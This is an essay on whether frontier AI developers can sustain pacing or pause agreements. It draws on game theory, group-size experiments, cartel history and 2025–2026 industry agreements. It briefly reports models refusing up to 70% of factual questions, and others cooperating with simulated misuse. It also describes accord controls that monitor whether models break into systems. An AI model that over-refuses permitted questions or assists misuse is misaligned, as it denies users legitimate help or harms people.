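Cooperation is even harder to sustain when the players know which round is the last. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma defect in the final round because they have no future cooperation to protect. Since nothing they do in the round before can change that, they defect there too, and the same reasoning works back to the first round. This reasoning applies equally to two players and to twenty, but not to a stag hunt, where slowing down is already the best response to a rival that slows.

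Developers do not know when their contest will end, which makes an agreement easier to sustain. Experiments on AI races imitate this uncertainty by stopping at random. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, each round after the fifth had a 20% chance of being the last. A pause with a fixed expiry date does have a last round, but the companies will compete again afterwards. The argument that cooperation unravels backward from a known last round would apply fully only if all the developers expected one of them to win by a particular date.

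### Punishing by racing

A trigger strategy works only if the other parties would carry out the punishment. Firms that punish a defector with a price war lose only profit, but AI developers that punish one by racing also add to a danger they share. A defector might reasonably doubt that the others would race, which makes agreement harder.

Fudenberg and Koh found that the threat to race is credible whenever pacing depends on it, at least for two companies that agree on the risk. If the risk is low enough that racing is the best reply to a racing rival, the threat is credible, and pacing can last if and only if both companies prefer it to a mutual race. If the risk is so high that a company would not race even against a racing rival, it cannot credibly threaten to race, but pacing is stable without the threat.

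This reassurance may not apply to real developers, because they disagree about the risk. A company that fears disaster might not race in response to a defection, and a bolder rival that knew this could defect without setting off a race. Such a mismatch could arise between just two developers, but it becomes more likely with each one added.

Punishing a defector by racing may become more dangerous as the group grows, depending on how disasters arise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the most capable company, so matching a rival that is already racing does not increase it. If instead each racing company had its own 1% chance per quarter of causing a disaster, the quarterly risk would be about 2% with two companies racing and nearly 6% with six. One company might be enough to take away the defector's lead, but then each company would prefer to let another do the punishing.

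Developers could look for penalties that don't involve racing. In price competition, firms sometimes punish only the defector. Shipping companies, for example, have chartered "fighting ships" to compete with a particular rival's vessels. Partners in a joint venture can punish a defector by investing less in the venture. Companies that deal with one another in several markets can protect cooperation in one by threatening to end it in the others. In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, two firms have one market to themselves and share a second with a third firm. By threatening to end cooperation in both markets, the two firms can lower the discount factor they need to sustain cooperation in the second from 0.67 to 0.60.

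### Harm that falls on the defector

A developer that secretly drops a safeguard may cause an accident that ruins it too, whereas a firm that undercuts a cartel risks only retaliation. This added risk makes agreement easier. If the defector's expected loss from an accident equals a quarter of one period's joint profit, the critical discount factor under the price formula falls from 0.50 to 0.33 for two developers, from 0.67 to 0.56 for three and from 0.83 to 0.78 for six.

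The same expected harm from a disaster deters defection less in a large group, because each member has more to gain by defecting. To deter defection without the threat of retaliation, the expected loss would have to be half of the joint profit with two developers and five sixths with six. The company itself must also expect this loss, and a developer that is already failing has few future profits to lose in a disaster.

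People may not respond to such risks as strongly as the formula implies. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, players who won or tied could still suffer a setback, and the more often they had chosen unsafe development, the higher the chance. Raising the maximum chance from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players chose unsafe development. However, the setback was a private loss of experimental earnings, which is a poor substitute for the prospect of a real disaster.

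## What happens to cooperation in laboratory experiments when the group grows?

Since the 1960s, economists have tested in the laboratory whether people cooperate when they could gain by it. In a typical experiment, each participant runs an imaginary firm, competes against the same few rivals in every round, and earns cash in proportion to the firm's profits. Participants usually cannot talk, so any collusion is tacit. Collusion tends to fall as the number of firms increases, which economists call the number effect.

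### Two, three and four firms

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments in which firms choose how much to produce, and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms over 25 rounds. They found some collusion between pairs of firms. Groups of three produced roughly the non-cooperative amount, which is the total when each firm produces whatever earns it the most given what the others produce. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced nearly as much as they would under perfect competition, where the price falls to cost.

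Earlier studies had not established whether four firms collude less than three. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined their results and added two new experiments with 368 participants. Collusion fell from two firms to three, and again from three to four. The drop from three to four appeared whether firms set prices or quantities, and whether or not they were equally strong. It is probably smaller than the drop from two to three, since earlier studies had failed to establish it.

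*From Imitation to Collusion* (Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, 2015) found no lasting collusion in groups of four, even over 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Six pairs and six groups of four took part, always playing with the same rivals. Three of the pairs eventually settled at the output that maximised their joint profit, and the other three stayed near the non-cooperative outcome. One group of four came close to colluding around round 800 and then slipped back. In the last 400 rounds, pairs earned on average 93% of the most they could have earned together, and groups of four earned 36%.

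Groups of four earned less than the 64% they would have earned at the non-cooperative outcome, so they competed harder than self-interest required. Imitation is a likely reason. The players did not know how output determined profit, but they could see what every rival had produced and earned. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces the most also earns the most in that round. A player who copies the most successful rival therefore produces more, and when everyone does this, they all earn less. AI developers also watch whichever company is ahead, and copying it could speed up a race in a similar way.

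In an earlier experiment of the same length, which Oechssler and colleagues partly repeated, markets of three also drifted towards collusion. Three firms may therefore be able to learn to cooperate without communicating if they have enough time.

### Is it the number or the incentives?

Each added firm changes the incentives to collude and defect, so the number effect could come from those changes rather than from the number itself. Two teams tried to separate these explanations by designing games in which the incentives stay the same as the group grows.

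*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martinez-Martinez and Normann, 2025) reports an experiment in which 142 participants each played 21 games in groups of two, three, four, six or nine. In the basic game, each player earned 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. In all other cases, payoffs depended on the share of the other players who cooperated. These four figures were the same for every group size, so the critical discount factor was 0.5 for every group size too. Players could change their choice at any moment, and each game stopped at random after 60 seconds on average.

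Cooperation fell with each increase in group size. In the sessions where players could only cooperate or defect, they cooperated 57% of the time in pairs and 13% of the time in groups of nine, averaged over the basic payoffs and two harsher versions. With practice, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 points in groups of three between the first seven games and the last seven, but it did not rise in groups of four or more.

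Martinez-Martinez and Normann attribute the fall to strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the others will cooperate, even when cooperation would benefit everyone. Suppose each player either follows a trigger strategy or defects from the start. In the basic game, starting out cooperatively lowers a player's first-round payoff by 4, whatever the others do. It raises the player's payoff by 4 in every later round, but only if all the others start out cooperatively too. If a player thinks that each of them will do so with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* − 1 will is *p*ⁿ⁻¹. With a discount factor of *δ*, the player expects to do at least as well by cooperating as by defecting when *p*ⁿ⁻¹ × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) is at least 1. The table gives the lowest *p* that satisfies this condition.

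| Players | Confidence needed in each other player, in the experiment | Confidence needed with a discount factor of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 14% |
| 3 | 4% | 37% |
| 4 | 12% | 51% |
| 6 | 28% | 67% |
| 9 | 45% | 78% |

The values in the middle column are low because the experiment's rounds lasted a tenth of a second, so players had many rounds still to come. The last column uses the discount factor from the earlier illustration, in which the contest between AI developers has a 10% chance of ending each quarter. With these payoffs, a developer with two rivals would need to be 37% sure that each will cooperate, and one with five rivals would need to be 67% sure, although the temptation to defect is the same in both cases.

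The theory predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. It implies that players in groups of nine should have cooperated if they thought each of the others had a 50% chance of cooperating, yet groups of four or more hardly ever reached full cooperation. The evidence for strategic uncertainty is also largely by elimination. The design rules out a change in the critical discount factor, which leaves doubt about others as the main explanation. Players who described themselves as more trusting did cooperate more, which gives this explanation a little direct support.

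Hanaki and Masiliūnas reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in an experiment with 360 participants, who acted as firms and chose how much to produce in each of 20 rounds. Under ordinary payoffs, larger groups cooperated less, as usual. Pairs produced 2% more than the non-cooperative amount, and groups of four produced 30% more. The researchers then made each firm's profit depend on its rivals' average output instead of their total, which kept incentives the same for two, three and four firms. With this change, average output was within 2% of the non-cooperative amount at every group size, and profits did not differ significantly.

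The experimenters concluded that the usual effect of adding firms comes from incentives, or from how easily players notice certain options, and not from the number of firms itself. When they reversed the labels on the options, so that higher numbers stood for lower output, production fell by about 9% of the non-cooperative amount. This effect was larger than that of adding firms, and seems to have arisen mainly because players were drawn to the number 10.

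In both experiments, individual players chose to cooperate more often in smaller groups, even when the incentives were equal. In the Hanaki and Masiliūnas experiment, players in pairs made collusive choices in 5.8 of the 20 rounds, compared with 4.1 in groups of three and 3.0 in groups of four. The averages were still equal because players in pairs also chose very high outputs more often. The two teams disagree on whether more frequent cooperation by individuals makes the group as a whole more cooperative.

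Differences in the rules may explain much of that disagreement. Hanaki and Masiliūnas told players that the number of rounds was fixed, so in theory collusion should have unravelled at any group size, and even pairs colluded little. Their players could also choose among many levels of output. Martinez-Martinez and Normann likewise let players in half of their sessions choose any level of cooperation with a slider. Cooperation there was much lower than in the all-or-nothing version, and group size no longer had a significant effect under the basic payoffs.

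With the slider, too few players were willing to raise their own level first and wait for others to follow. This is surprising, because one might expect players to build trust by starting small. It suggests that developers may find it easier to keep an agreement that sets a clear limit, such as no training runs of a certain kind before a certain date, than a general promise to slow down.

A strong incentive to defect can also reduce cooperation in small groups. When Martinez-Martinez and Normann raised a lone defector's payoff from 18 to 22, even pairs cooperated less, and the remaining effect of group size was not statistically significant. Having three developers instead of six may therefore help most with agreements that are already fairly attractive to keep.

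### What talking changes

Companies that want to cooperate would normally prefer to discuss it. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, had 168 students set prices of up to 100 in markets of two, four, six or eight firms. The firm with the lowest price won all the customers, and firms that tied for the lowest price shared them. In most markets, the players could not communicate in the first part of the experiment, but in the second they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round, though their promises were not binding.

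| Firms | Average price without talking | Average price with talking | Gain from talking | Chance of returning to a price of 100 in the round after a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 | 19% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 | 9% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 | 4% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 | 1% |

Prices, and therefore total profits, rose in all 24 markets once the players could talk. Groups of eight firms that talked did about as well as pairs that did not. Talking helped groups of four the most. Pairs had less to gain because they already colluded fairly well without talking, while groups of six and eight found collusion harder even with messages. The peak at four is uncertain, since each group size had only six markets and the difference in gains between pairs and groups of four narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fonseca and Normann also warn against reading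 their results quantitatively.

Whether competing AI developers may talk to each other depends on antitrust law and on what they want to discuss. These results suggest that four or more developers will achieve very little if they can only observe and copy each other's actions. Six that can negotiate openly might do better than two that don't communicate. For a group of about six, permission to talk could matter more than having one or two fewer members.

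Permission to talk might help even if it were temporary. Six other groups of four could talk in the first part but not in the second. Their average price in the second part was 67, compared with 6 in groups of four that had not yet talked. Experience alone does not explain the difference, because groups that never talked averaged 3 in the first part and 6 in the second. Developers that had negotiated an agreement might likewise keep to it for some time after they had to stop meeting.

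However, talking did not make agreements secure. Groups of six and eight kept every price at 100 for only about four rounds at a time, compared with 11 rounds for pairs and 16 for groups of four. Larger groups were also much worse at repairing an agreement once the price had fallen below 99 (last column of the table). By the last five rounds, the average price in groups of eight had fallen to 39.

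After every round, the players also saw the price each firm had charged, so nobody could cheat in secret. Developers would lack this advantage. Talking helped the players agree on a price and settle disputes, but the experiment does not show how much it would help a group that could not tell who had broken a promise.

Communication seems to work at least partly by reducing strategic uncertainty. Martinez-Martinez and Normann describe separate experiments with groups of two, four and ten in which communication helped players overcome their doubts about one another and coordinate.

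### When larger groups do no worse

Results are quite different when players contribute to a shared good instead of running competing firms. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 experiments with 1,908 participants in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each of ten rounds, a player received 50 tokens. Each token kept paid one cent to that player alone. In most of the experiments, each token given to the group paid every member, including the giver, either 0.30 or 0.75 cents. The individual return is this amount divided by the one cent the giver gave up. Since it was always less than 1, a player who cared only about money would keep every token, although the group would earn the most if everyone gave all their tokens.

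At an individual return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 gave a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10, so free-riding does not always get worse as groups grow. At 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. Most participants played for extra course credit over several weeks, but the result does not seem to depend on this, because three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session gave even more.

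Much of the contrast with Olson's prediction comes from holding the individual return constant, which makes the tokens a good that members can share without loss. At a return of 0.30, a contributed token is worth a total of 1.2 cents to a group of four and 30 cents to a group of 100. If everyone went from giving nothing to giving everything, each member would gain 10 cents a round in the group of four and $14.50 in the group of 100. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, had already found that larger groups did worse when growth reduced the return to each member, as it does when members crowd one another out. In the later experiments, cutting the return to 0.03 also lowered giving in groups of 40.

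Later results are mixed but broadly similar to the earlier ones. Martinez-Martinez and Normann cite an experiment with 1,110 participants in which larger groups contributed more. In another experiment, groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the individual return was low, but less when it was high.

A few defectors do much less harm in these experiments than in the market games, because the players provide what Olson called an inclusive good, whereas the firms in the market games compete for an exclusive one. Groups of 100 typically gave about 30 to 40% of their tokens, and by the last round more than a third of their members were giving nothing. Participation at that level could still be very useful if developers were sharing reports of misuse, but a pause would fail with it.

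### What students can show about companies

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students, who typically earned the equivalent of €10 to €20 when they played for cash. The chief executive of an AI company may have billions of dollars at stake, answers to investors, and can take weeks to make a decision. Hanaki and Masiliūnas mention an experiment in which students colluded more in pairs than in groups of three, but managers showed no significant difference. This is a reason not to assume that company leaders would respond to group size as students do, though it does not prove that group size has no effect on managers.

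The experiments also leave out conditions that could make cooperation easier or harder. The players were anonymous, while the leaders of AI companies know one another, which might create trust or worsen old rivalries. Most experiments gave every player the same strength and information, but real developers differ in both and can hide much of what they do.

Experiments are better at comparing conditions than at predicting levels of cooperation. An experimenter can add players while holding the rules fixed and can observe every group, including those that never cooperate. *Tacit Collusion* (Engel, 2015) argued that antitrust authorities have neglected more than 50 years of such evidence when judging whether a merger would make collusion more likely. This evidence suggests that competitors find it harder to cooperate without communicating as their number grows, and that talking helps. It does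 not show that cooperation among AI developers will fail at four, since the threshold depends on payoffs and rules that no experiment has matched to theirs.

Motives also differ. Players in a market experiment collude only to earn more from simulated customers. People who run AI companies may also want to avoid a disaster that could harm them and their families, and none of these experiments measured how much more cooperation that motive would produce.

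## What do real cartels show, and how far does the comparison with safety agreements hold?

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to raise prices, restrict output or divide up customers. Cartels provide evidence that experiments with students cannot, because real companies run them, sometimes for decades and with large sums at stake. Most are now illegal, so members have to keep the agreement secret and cannot ask a court to enforce it.

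### How long cartels last and why they end

Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed several decades of cartel research in *What Determines Cartel Success?*. The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the study, and typically about five. Of 42 international cartels that authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, about twice as many lasted four to six years, and a few lasted more than fifteen. One of these, in the pesticide aluminium phosphide, collapsed within months because a major producer refused to raise its prices. Cartels are not unusually short-lived, since about 60% of firms that enter a market in the United States leave it within five years.

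Secret cheating seldom ended cartels. Levenstein and Suslow looked closely at 19 industries with 50 periods of collusion. New competitors ended just over a third of these periods, and disputes over terms, such as market shares, ended about a quarter. War ended 15%, and legal action a little over 10%. Cheating ended only three periods. Broader statistical studies attribute between 24% and 59% of breakdowns to internal conflict, but they count cheating and open disagreement together.

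Levenstein and Suslow think cheating was rare in successful cartels because the members had invested heavily in watching one another, so its rarity does not mean that AI developers could ignore it. In the 1990s, for example, citric acid makers exchanged monthly sales figures. A company that had sold more than its quota by the end of the year had to buy citric acid from one that had sold less.

Arrangements like this one seem to work better than the permanent retaliation of a trigger strategy. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), a later study of 81 international cartels, found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, though retaliation may be a symptom of a failing cartel as well as a cause.

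The theory's prediction about patience fits the evidence better. The 2011 study found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates did not. Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, however, found that among more than 500 cartels prosecuted in the United States between 1961 and 2013, breakups were more common when real interest rates were high. Both results suggest that an agreement among AI developers would be more likely to break down when one of them was short of money.

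### How many members cartels have

Most known cartels are small, but not as small as the groups that collude without talking in experiments. *An Empirical Survey of Price Fixing Conspiracies* (Hay and Kelley, 1974) examined criminal cases that the US Department of Justice won or settled between 1963 and 1972. The median case involved seven firms, and nearly 80% involved ten or fewer. *Cartels Portrayed* (Connor, 2011) covered a much larger set of cartels, all international and discovered between 1990 and 2010. Of the 628 whose members Connor could count, 65% had six members or fewer, and 22% had more than ten.

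Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, compared cartels like these with the markets in which officials expect tacit collusion. When two companies want to merge, the European Commission considers whether the firms left in the market would be likely to collude tacitly. Davies and Olczak studied 25 mergers in which the Commission intervened, covering 222 markets. The Commission objected on grounds of tacit collusion in 29 of those markets, nearly always because two firms of similar size would dominate. If the largest firm would have 45% of the market, their statistical model predicts this objection only when the second largest would have more than 35%.

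They then looked at 41 cartels that the Commission had successfully prosecuted. The median cartel had five members, only eight cartels had two, and the members often differed greatly in size. Just five of the 41 had a structure in which the Commission expected tacit collusion. The merger decisions record what officials feared, not what firms later did, so they are weak evidence about tacit collusion. The cartels are better evidence that five or six unequal companies can cooperate if they communicate. A group of six AI developers would be about as large as a typical cartel.

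It is much less clear whether adding members shortens a cartel's life. Burnier da Silveira's *The Determinants of Cartel Duration in Brazil* (2025) uses one of the newest datasets, covering all 120 cartels the Brazilian authority punished up to 2022. The table compares his result with those of the European and Korean studies he reviews, the 2011 study by Levenstein and Suslow, and two older American studies, one by Richard Posner and one by Andrew Dick.

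| Cartels studied | Did those with more members last longer? |
|---|---|
| 107 price-fixing cases in the US (Posner) | Yes: 64% of those with more than ten firms lasted at least six years, against 52% of the others |
| 111 periods of collusion among US exporters (Dick) | Yes |
| 81 international cartels (Levenstein and Suslow) | No significant difference |
| 41 in the European Union | No, they ended sooner |
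| 388 in Korea | No, they generally ended sooner |
| 120 in Brazil (Burnier da Silveira) | Yes: 5.3 years on average with ten or more accused firms, against 3.2 with fewer |

The Brazilian figures count every accused firm, including some the authority may have acquitted, and the number of firms had no statistically significant effect in the regressions. Even so, the studies together do not show the steady decline that the simplest theory predicts. A cartel's market share is a somewhat better guide to how long it lasts. Three of the studies in the 2006 review found that cartels controlling more of their market lasted longer, which fits the finding that newcomers are the most common cause of collapse.

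### What the records leave out

Researchers can study only cartels that have been discovered. Three firms may be able to collude with few or no conversations and leave little evidence, while ten may need regular meetings, written quotas and a secretary. Suppose an economy contains 200 colluding groups of three firms and 50 of ten, and the authorities catch 10% of the small groups and 40% of the large ones. The records would then contain 20 of each, although small groups were four times as common.

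Detection also distorts the figures on duration. If the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering a cartel each year, they will catch 10% of cartels that would last one year and 65% of those that would last ten. The records would therefore contain too many long-lived cartels, although prosecution also cuts some of them short. A long-lived cartel also has more opportunity to admit new members, so large membership may be a result of long life rather than a cause of it.

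A count of cartels also doesn't show how often groups of a given size succeed. The significance of Connor's finding that 65% of cartels had six members or fewer depends on how many firms industries typically have. A British study by George Symeonidis, which Levenstein and Suslow describe in their review, comes closer to an answer. British firms had to register their agreements from 1956, so he could compare 71 industries that colluded openly with 80 that did not. Collusion was more common in more concentrated industries, but only up to a point, beyond which it became less common. In the most concentrated industries, the firms may have been too unequal to agree, or so few that they did not need an explicit agreement.

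Collusion can also change the number of firms. High prices keep weak companies in business, and after British courts struck down most of the registered agreements, many of the affected industries became more concentrated. For these reasons, the field evidence cannot confirm or refute the sharp drop in cooperation seen in laboratory experiments when groups grow from two firms to four. It does show that large groups of competitors can sometimes keep an agreement.

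### Why large cartels relied on trade associations

Large cartels usually had help from a third party, such as a trade association or an accounting firm. In Connor's data, the 73 cartels with known third-party support had 15.5 members on average, while the others had 4.7. Hay and Kelley found a trade association in seven of the eight cases that involved more than 15 firms. Levenstein and Suslow found that an industry association or a government played a key part in every international cartel of the 1990s with more than about six members.

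Besides acting as a central office, an association can collect information that rivals would not give one another directly. European cardboard makers sent reports on their orders, production and sales to Fides, a Swiss company, which returned only the combined figures. When American sugar refiners accused another refiner of breaking the rules, the Sugar Institute heard its defence. If a refiner had broken the rules, the others usually ignored or matched the violation instead of starting a price war.

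Building such an organisation can take years. Swedish brewers negotiated for about a decade with little success before they formed a cartel with better controls in 1894. Another cartel, formed in 1906 with a stronger association behind it, lasted 50 years. The brewers' agreements had between 23 and 193 participants at different times.

A trade association does not guarantee that a cartel will last, and it leaves evidence for investigators. Brazilian cartels lasted about four years on average with or without one. In their 2011 study, Levenstein and Suslow found that trade associations made cartels more likely to end through antitrust action but less likely to collapse by themselves. A lawful safety agreement could gain that stability without the antitrust risk. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might play a similar role, but to police a pause it would need access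 to records far more sensitive than monthly sales.

### Where safety agreements have the advantage

Members of an illegal cartel cannot sue a partner that cheats. Developers with a lawful agreement could sign a contract, appoint an arbitrator and set damages in advance. They could also write down their rules and hire inspectors without worrying that the records might be used to convict them.

Official backing seems to have helped some cartels. Japanese export cartels, which their government actively supported, lasted ten years on average, longer than any other group in the statistical studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed. From 1933 to 1935, American industries could write codes of conduct that were in effect exempt from antitrust law. Steel makers cooperated so well under theirs that when sales fell unexpectedly, they blamed weak demand rather than suspecting one another of cheating.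 Macaroni makers had the same exemption but failed to collude because their costs differed too much for them to agree on a price. Legal force would probably help developers much more if they already wanted similar terms.

An agreement can also be lawful without being enforceable. Before the Second World War, many international cartels were legal outside the United States, but their members generally assumed that no court would uphold the contracts. An agreement among AI developers might not even be lawful, because a good cause does not exempt competitors from antitrust law, as the case against European carmakers that colluded over emissions technology showed.

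The other advantage is that outsiders may want a safety agreement to last. A cartel overcharges its customers, so they have reason to expose it. If a safety agreement protects the public, employees, journalists and governments have reason to expose those who break it. An engineer could also report a secret training run without confessing to a part in a crime, unlike an insider who reports a cartel.

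This advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because customers have rarely brought cartels down. The citric acid cartel sold to Coca-Cola, Mars and Procter & Gamble, and Levenstein and Suslow found no sign that these companies used their resources to break it up. They knew of only one large customer whose complaint prompted an investigation of a modern international cartel, a steel firm that objected to the price of graphite electrodes. Some large buyers benefited from cartels, which gave them discounts that their smaller competitors did not get. Customers can oppose safety agreements too, and some consumers have sued AI companies over an alleged slowdown.

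### Where price cartels have the advantage

Cartel members keep the extra profit, whereas most of the benefit of safer AI goes to people outside the companies. Suppose a pause is worth 100 to the world and costs the developers 10 in lost profit, but only 5 of the benefit reaches them. Developers who cared only about their own gains would turn it down. The benefit to outsiders therefore does little to make companies sign an agreement, even though it gives outsiders a reason to support one.

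Breaches of a safety agreement are also harder to detect than cheating in a cartel. Stigler (1964) regarded the policing of secret price cuts as the central problem of collusion, but a firm profits from a price cut only if customers hear of it, and customers tend to tell rival sellers. Rayon buyers even spread false rumours that some producers were cheating, hoping the others would respond with real price cuts. A developer can gain from a forbidden training run without telling any customer, so the detection lag, the time before its rivals discover the breach, may last until it releases a model months later.

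Cartels can often recover from a breach. International steel producers formed four cartels between 1926 and 1933. The second lasted six months and the third about two months, but the fourth lasted six years. Two of the statistical studies found that cartels with more previous experience lasted longer, which suggests that members learned from their failures. Price wars cost members money, but afterwards they could usually still compete about as well as before.

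AI developers might not get a second attempt at an agreement if a breach gave one company a decisive technical lead. In the bromine industry, Dow Chemical had agreed to leave certain markets to German producers, who could punish a breach by exporting to Dow's own markets. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, Dow began selling in the markets it had promised to avoid. A developer with a large enough lead would similarly have little reason to fear retaliation. Smaller breaches would be easier to repair. A company that exceeded a training limit could, for example, wait longer before its next run, much as citric acid makers compensated one another for excess sales.

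Rapid change also puts AI developers at a disadvantage. Levenstein and Suslow concluded that established cartels cope well with predictable ups and downs, but that very fast growth and unexpected shocks undermine them. Symeonidis found collusion most often in British industries with moderate growth, and less often in those that spent heavily on research and advertising. Frontier AI is growing fast and spends very heavily on research. But the British industries colluded over prices, so their record is only indirect evidence about agreements to restrain research itself.

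Change matters because no agreement can anticipate everything. The sugar refiners sold a simple product, yet they met weekly, partly to close loopholes, because members kept finding ways to compete that the rules didn't cover. A limit on the computing power used in training might similarly lead AI developers to look for gains from better algorithms or from more computation after training. They would then have to renegotiate the terms every few months, and disputes over terms ended far more of the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow examined closely than cheating did.

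## What have frontier AI developers agreed so far, and in what numbers?

AI developers have made several public agreements since 2023, each involving between two and twenty companies. None carries a formal penalty or sets a common limit on how fast the companies may improve their models. The agreements differ in how precise their promises are and in whether outsiders can tell if a company has kept them.

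### Two companies test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results that August. OpenAI tested two of Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards so that the other could test the models themselves rather than the filters around them.

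Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often but also made more mistakes.

Compliance was easy to see, because each company either published its findings or didn't. The exchange also required little of either company. The models were already on sale, so testing them didn't delay their release, and neither company promised to fix what the other found or to repeat the exercise. During the exchange, Anthropic accused OpenAI staff of breaching its terms of service and cut off their general access to Claude, but it kept access open for safety testing. Two rivals can evidently maintain a small safety agreement during a commercial dispute, but this is weak evidence that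 they could maintain one that required much more of them.

### One, three and six: June to November 2026

Felstead recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause in an essay about recursive self-improvement, the process of AI systems designing and building their own successors. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. A company playing a stag hunt would make this offer, but so might one that did not want to stop and doubted that anyone would accept.

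Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested something less drastic on 14 July, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He wanted an American-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US stockbrokers. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing such a body before Amodei published his first essay on pacing. By 15 September they had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal.

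In that essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which a company can take alone and which does not itself slow development. Amodei argued that nobody could verify a promise to slow down without it.

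Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied almost at once that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same basis, as Constantin reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Altman said details would follow. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted only that Amodei was right.

OpenAI and Anthropic had thus reached a common commitment by announcing and matching, without negotiating a text. Olson's theory gives little reason to expect this. Amodei's November essay offers a possible explanation. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Matching then helps a company recruit staff, a benefit it keeps for itself and so a selective incentive in Olson's sense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing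 the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set its example, and so draws its rivals into the race. An offer of desks and badges for evaluators is also much easier to match than a delay in training.

By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had named their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would support outside testing before models are deployed, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and decide who is qualified to audit them. These plans come from The Information's interviews with unnamed people, as relayed by 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The working group had not settled whether SAFA would run tests itself or who could join. It did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round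 of evaluations, though the standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough.

The three companies first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order, 李 reports, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The change matters because, unless a law requires membership, a developer that dislikes SAFA's findings could leave. American law requires most stockbrokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them.

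Zuckerberg and Huang did sign the next agreement. On 29 September they joined Musk, Amodei and the leaders of Google and OpenAI at the White House, where President Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that developers of frontier models are supposed to establish:

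- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board, which hears from all of these and makes sure that problems are fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

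Under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers lets one signatory check whether another has kept its word. A developer that wanted to make its own restraint depend on its rivals' would learn little from the accord about what they were doing. Two months is also too short to judge compliance. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but it had promised to do so before the accord.

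On 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on using new models to build their successors, and ban training or deploying models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. Anthropic also took several steps alone. Besides the 14-day wait and the delay of at least six weeks to its next model, it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and Parekh reports that the pause is to last until its filters against misuse improve.

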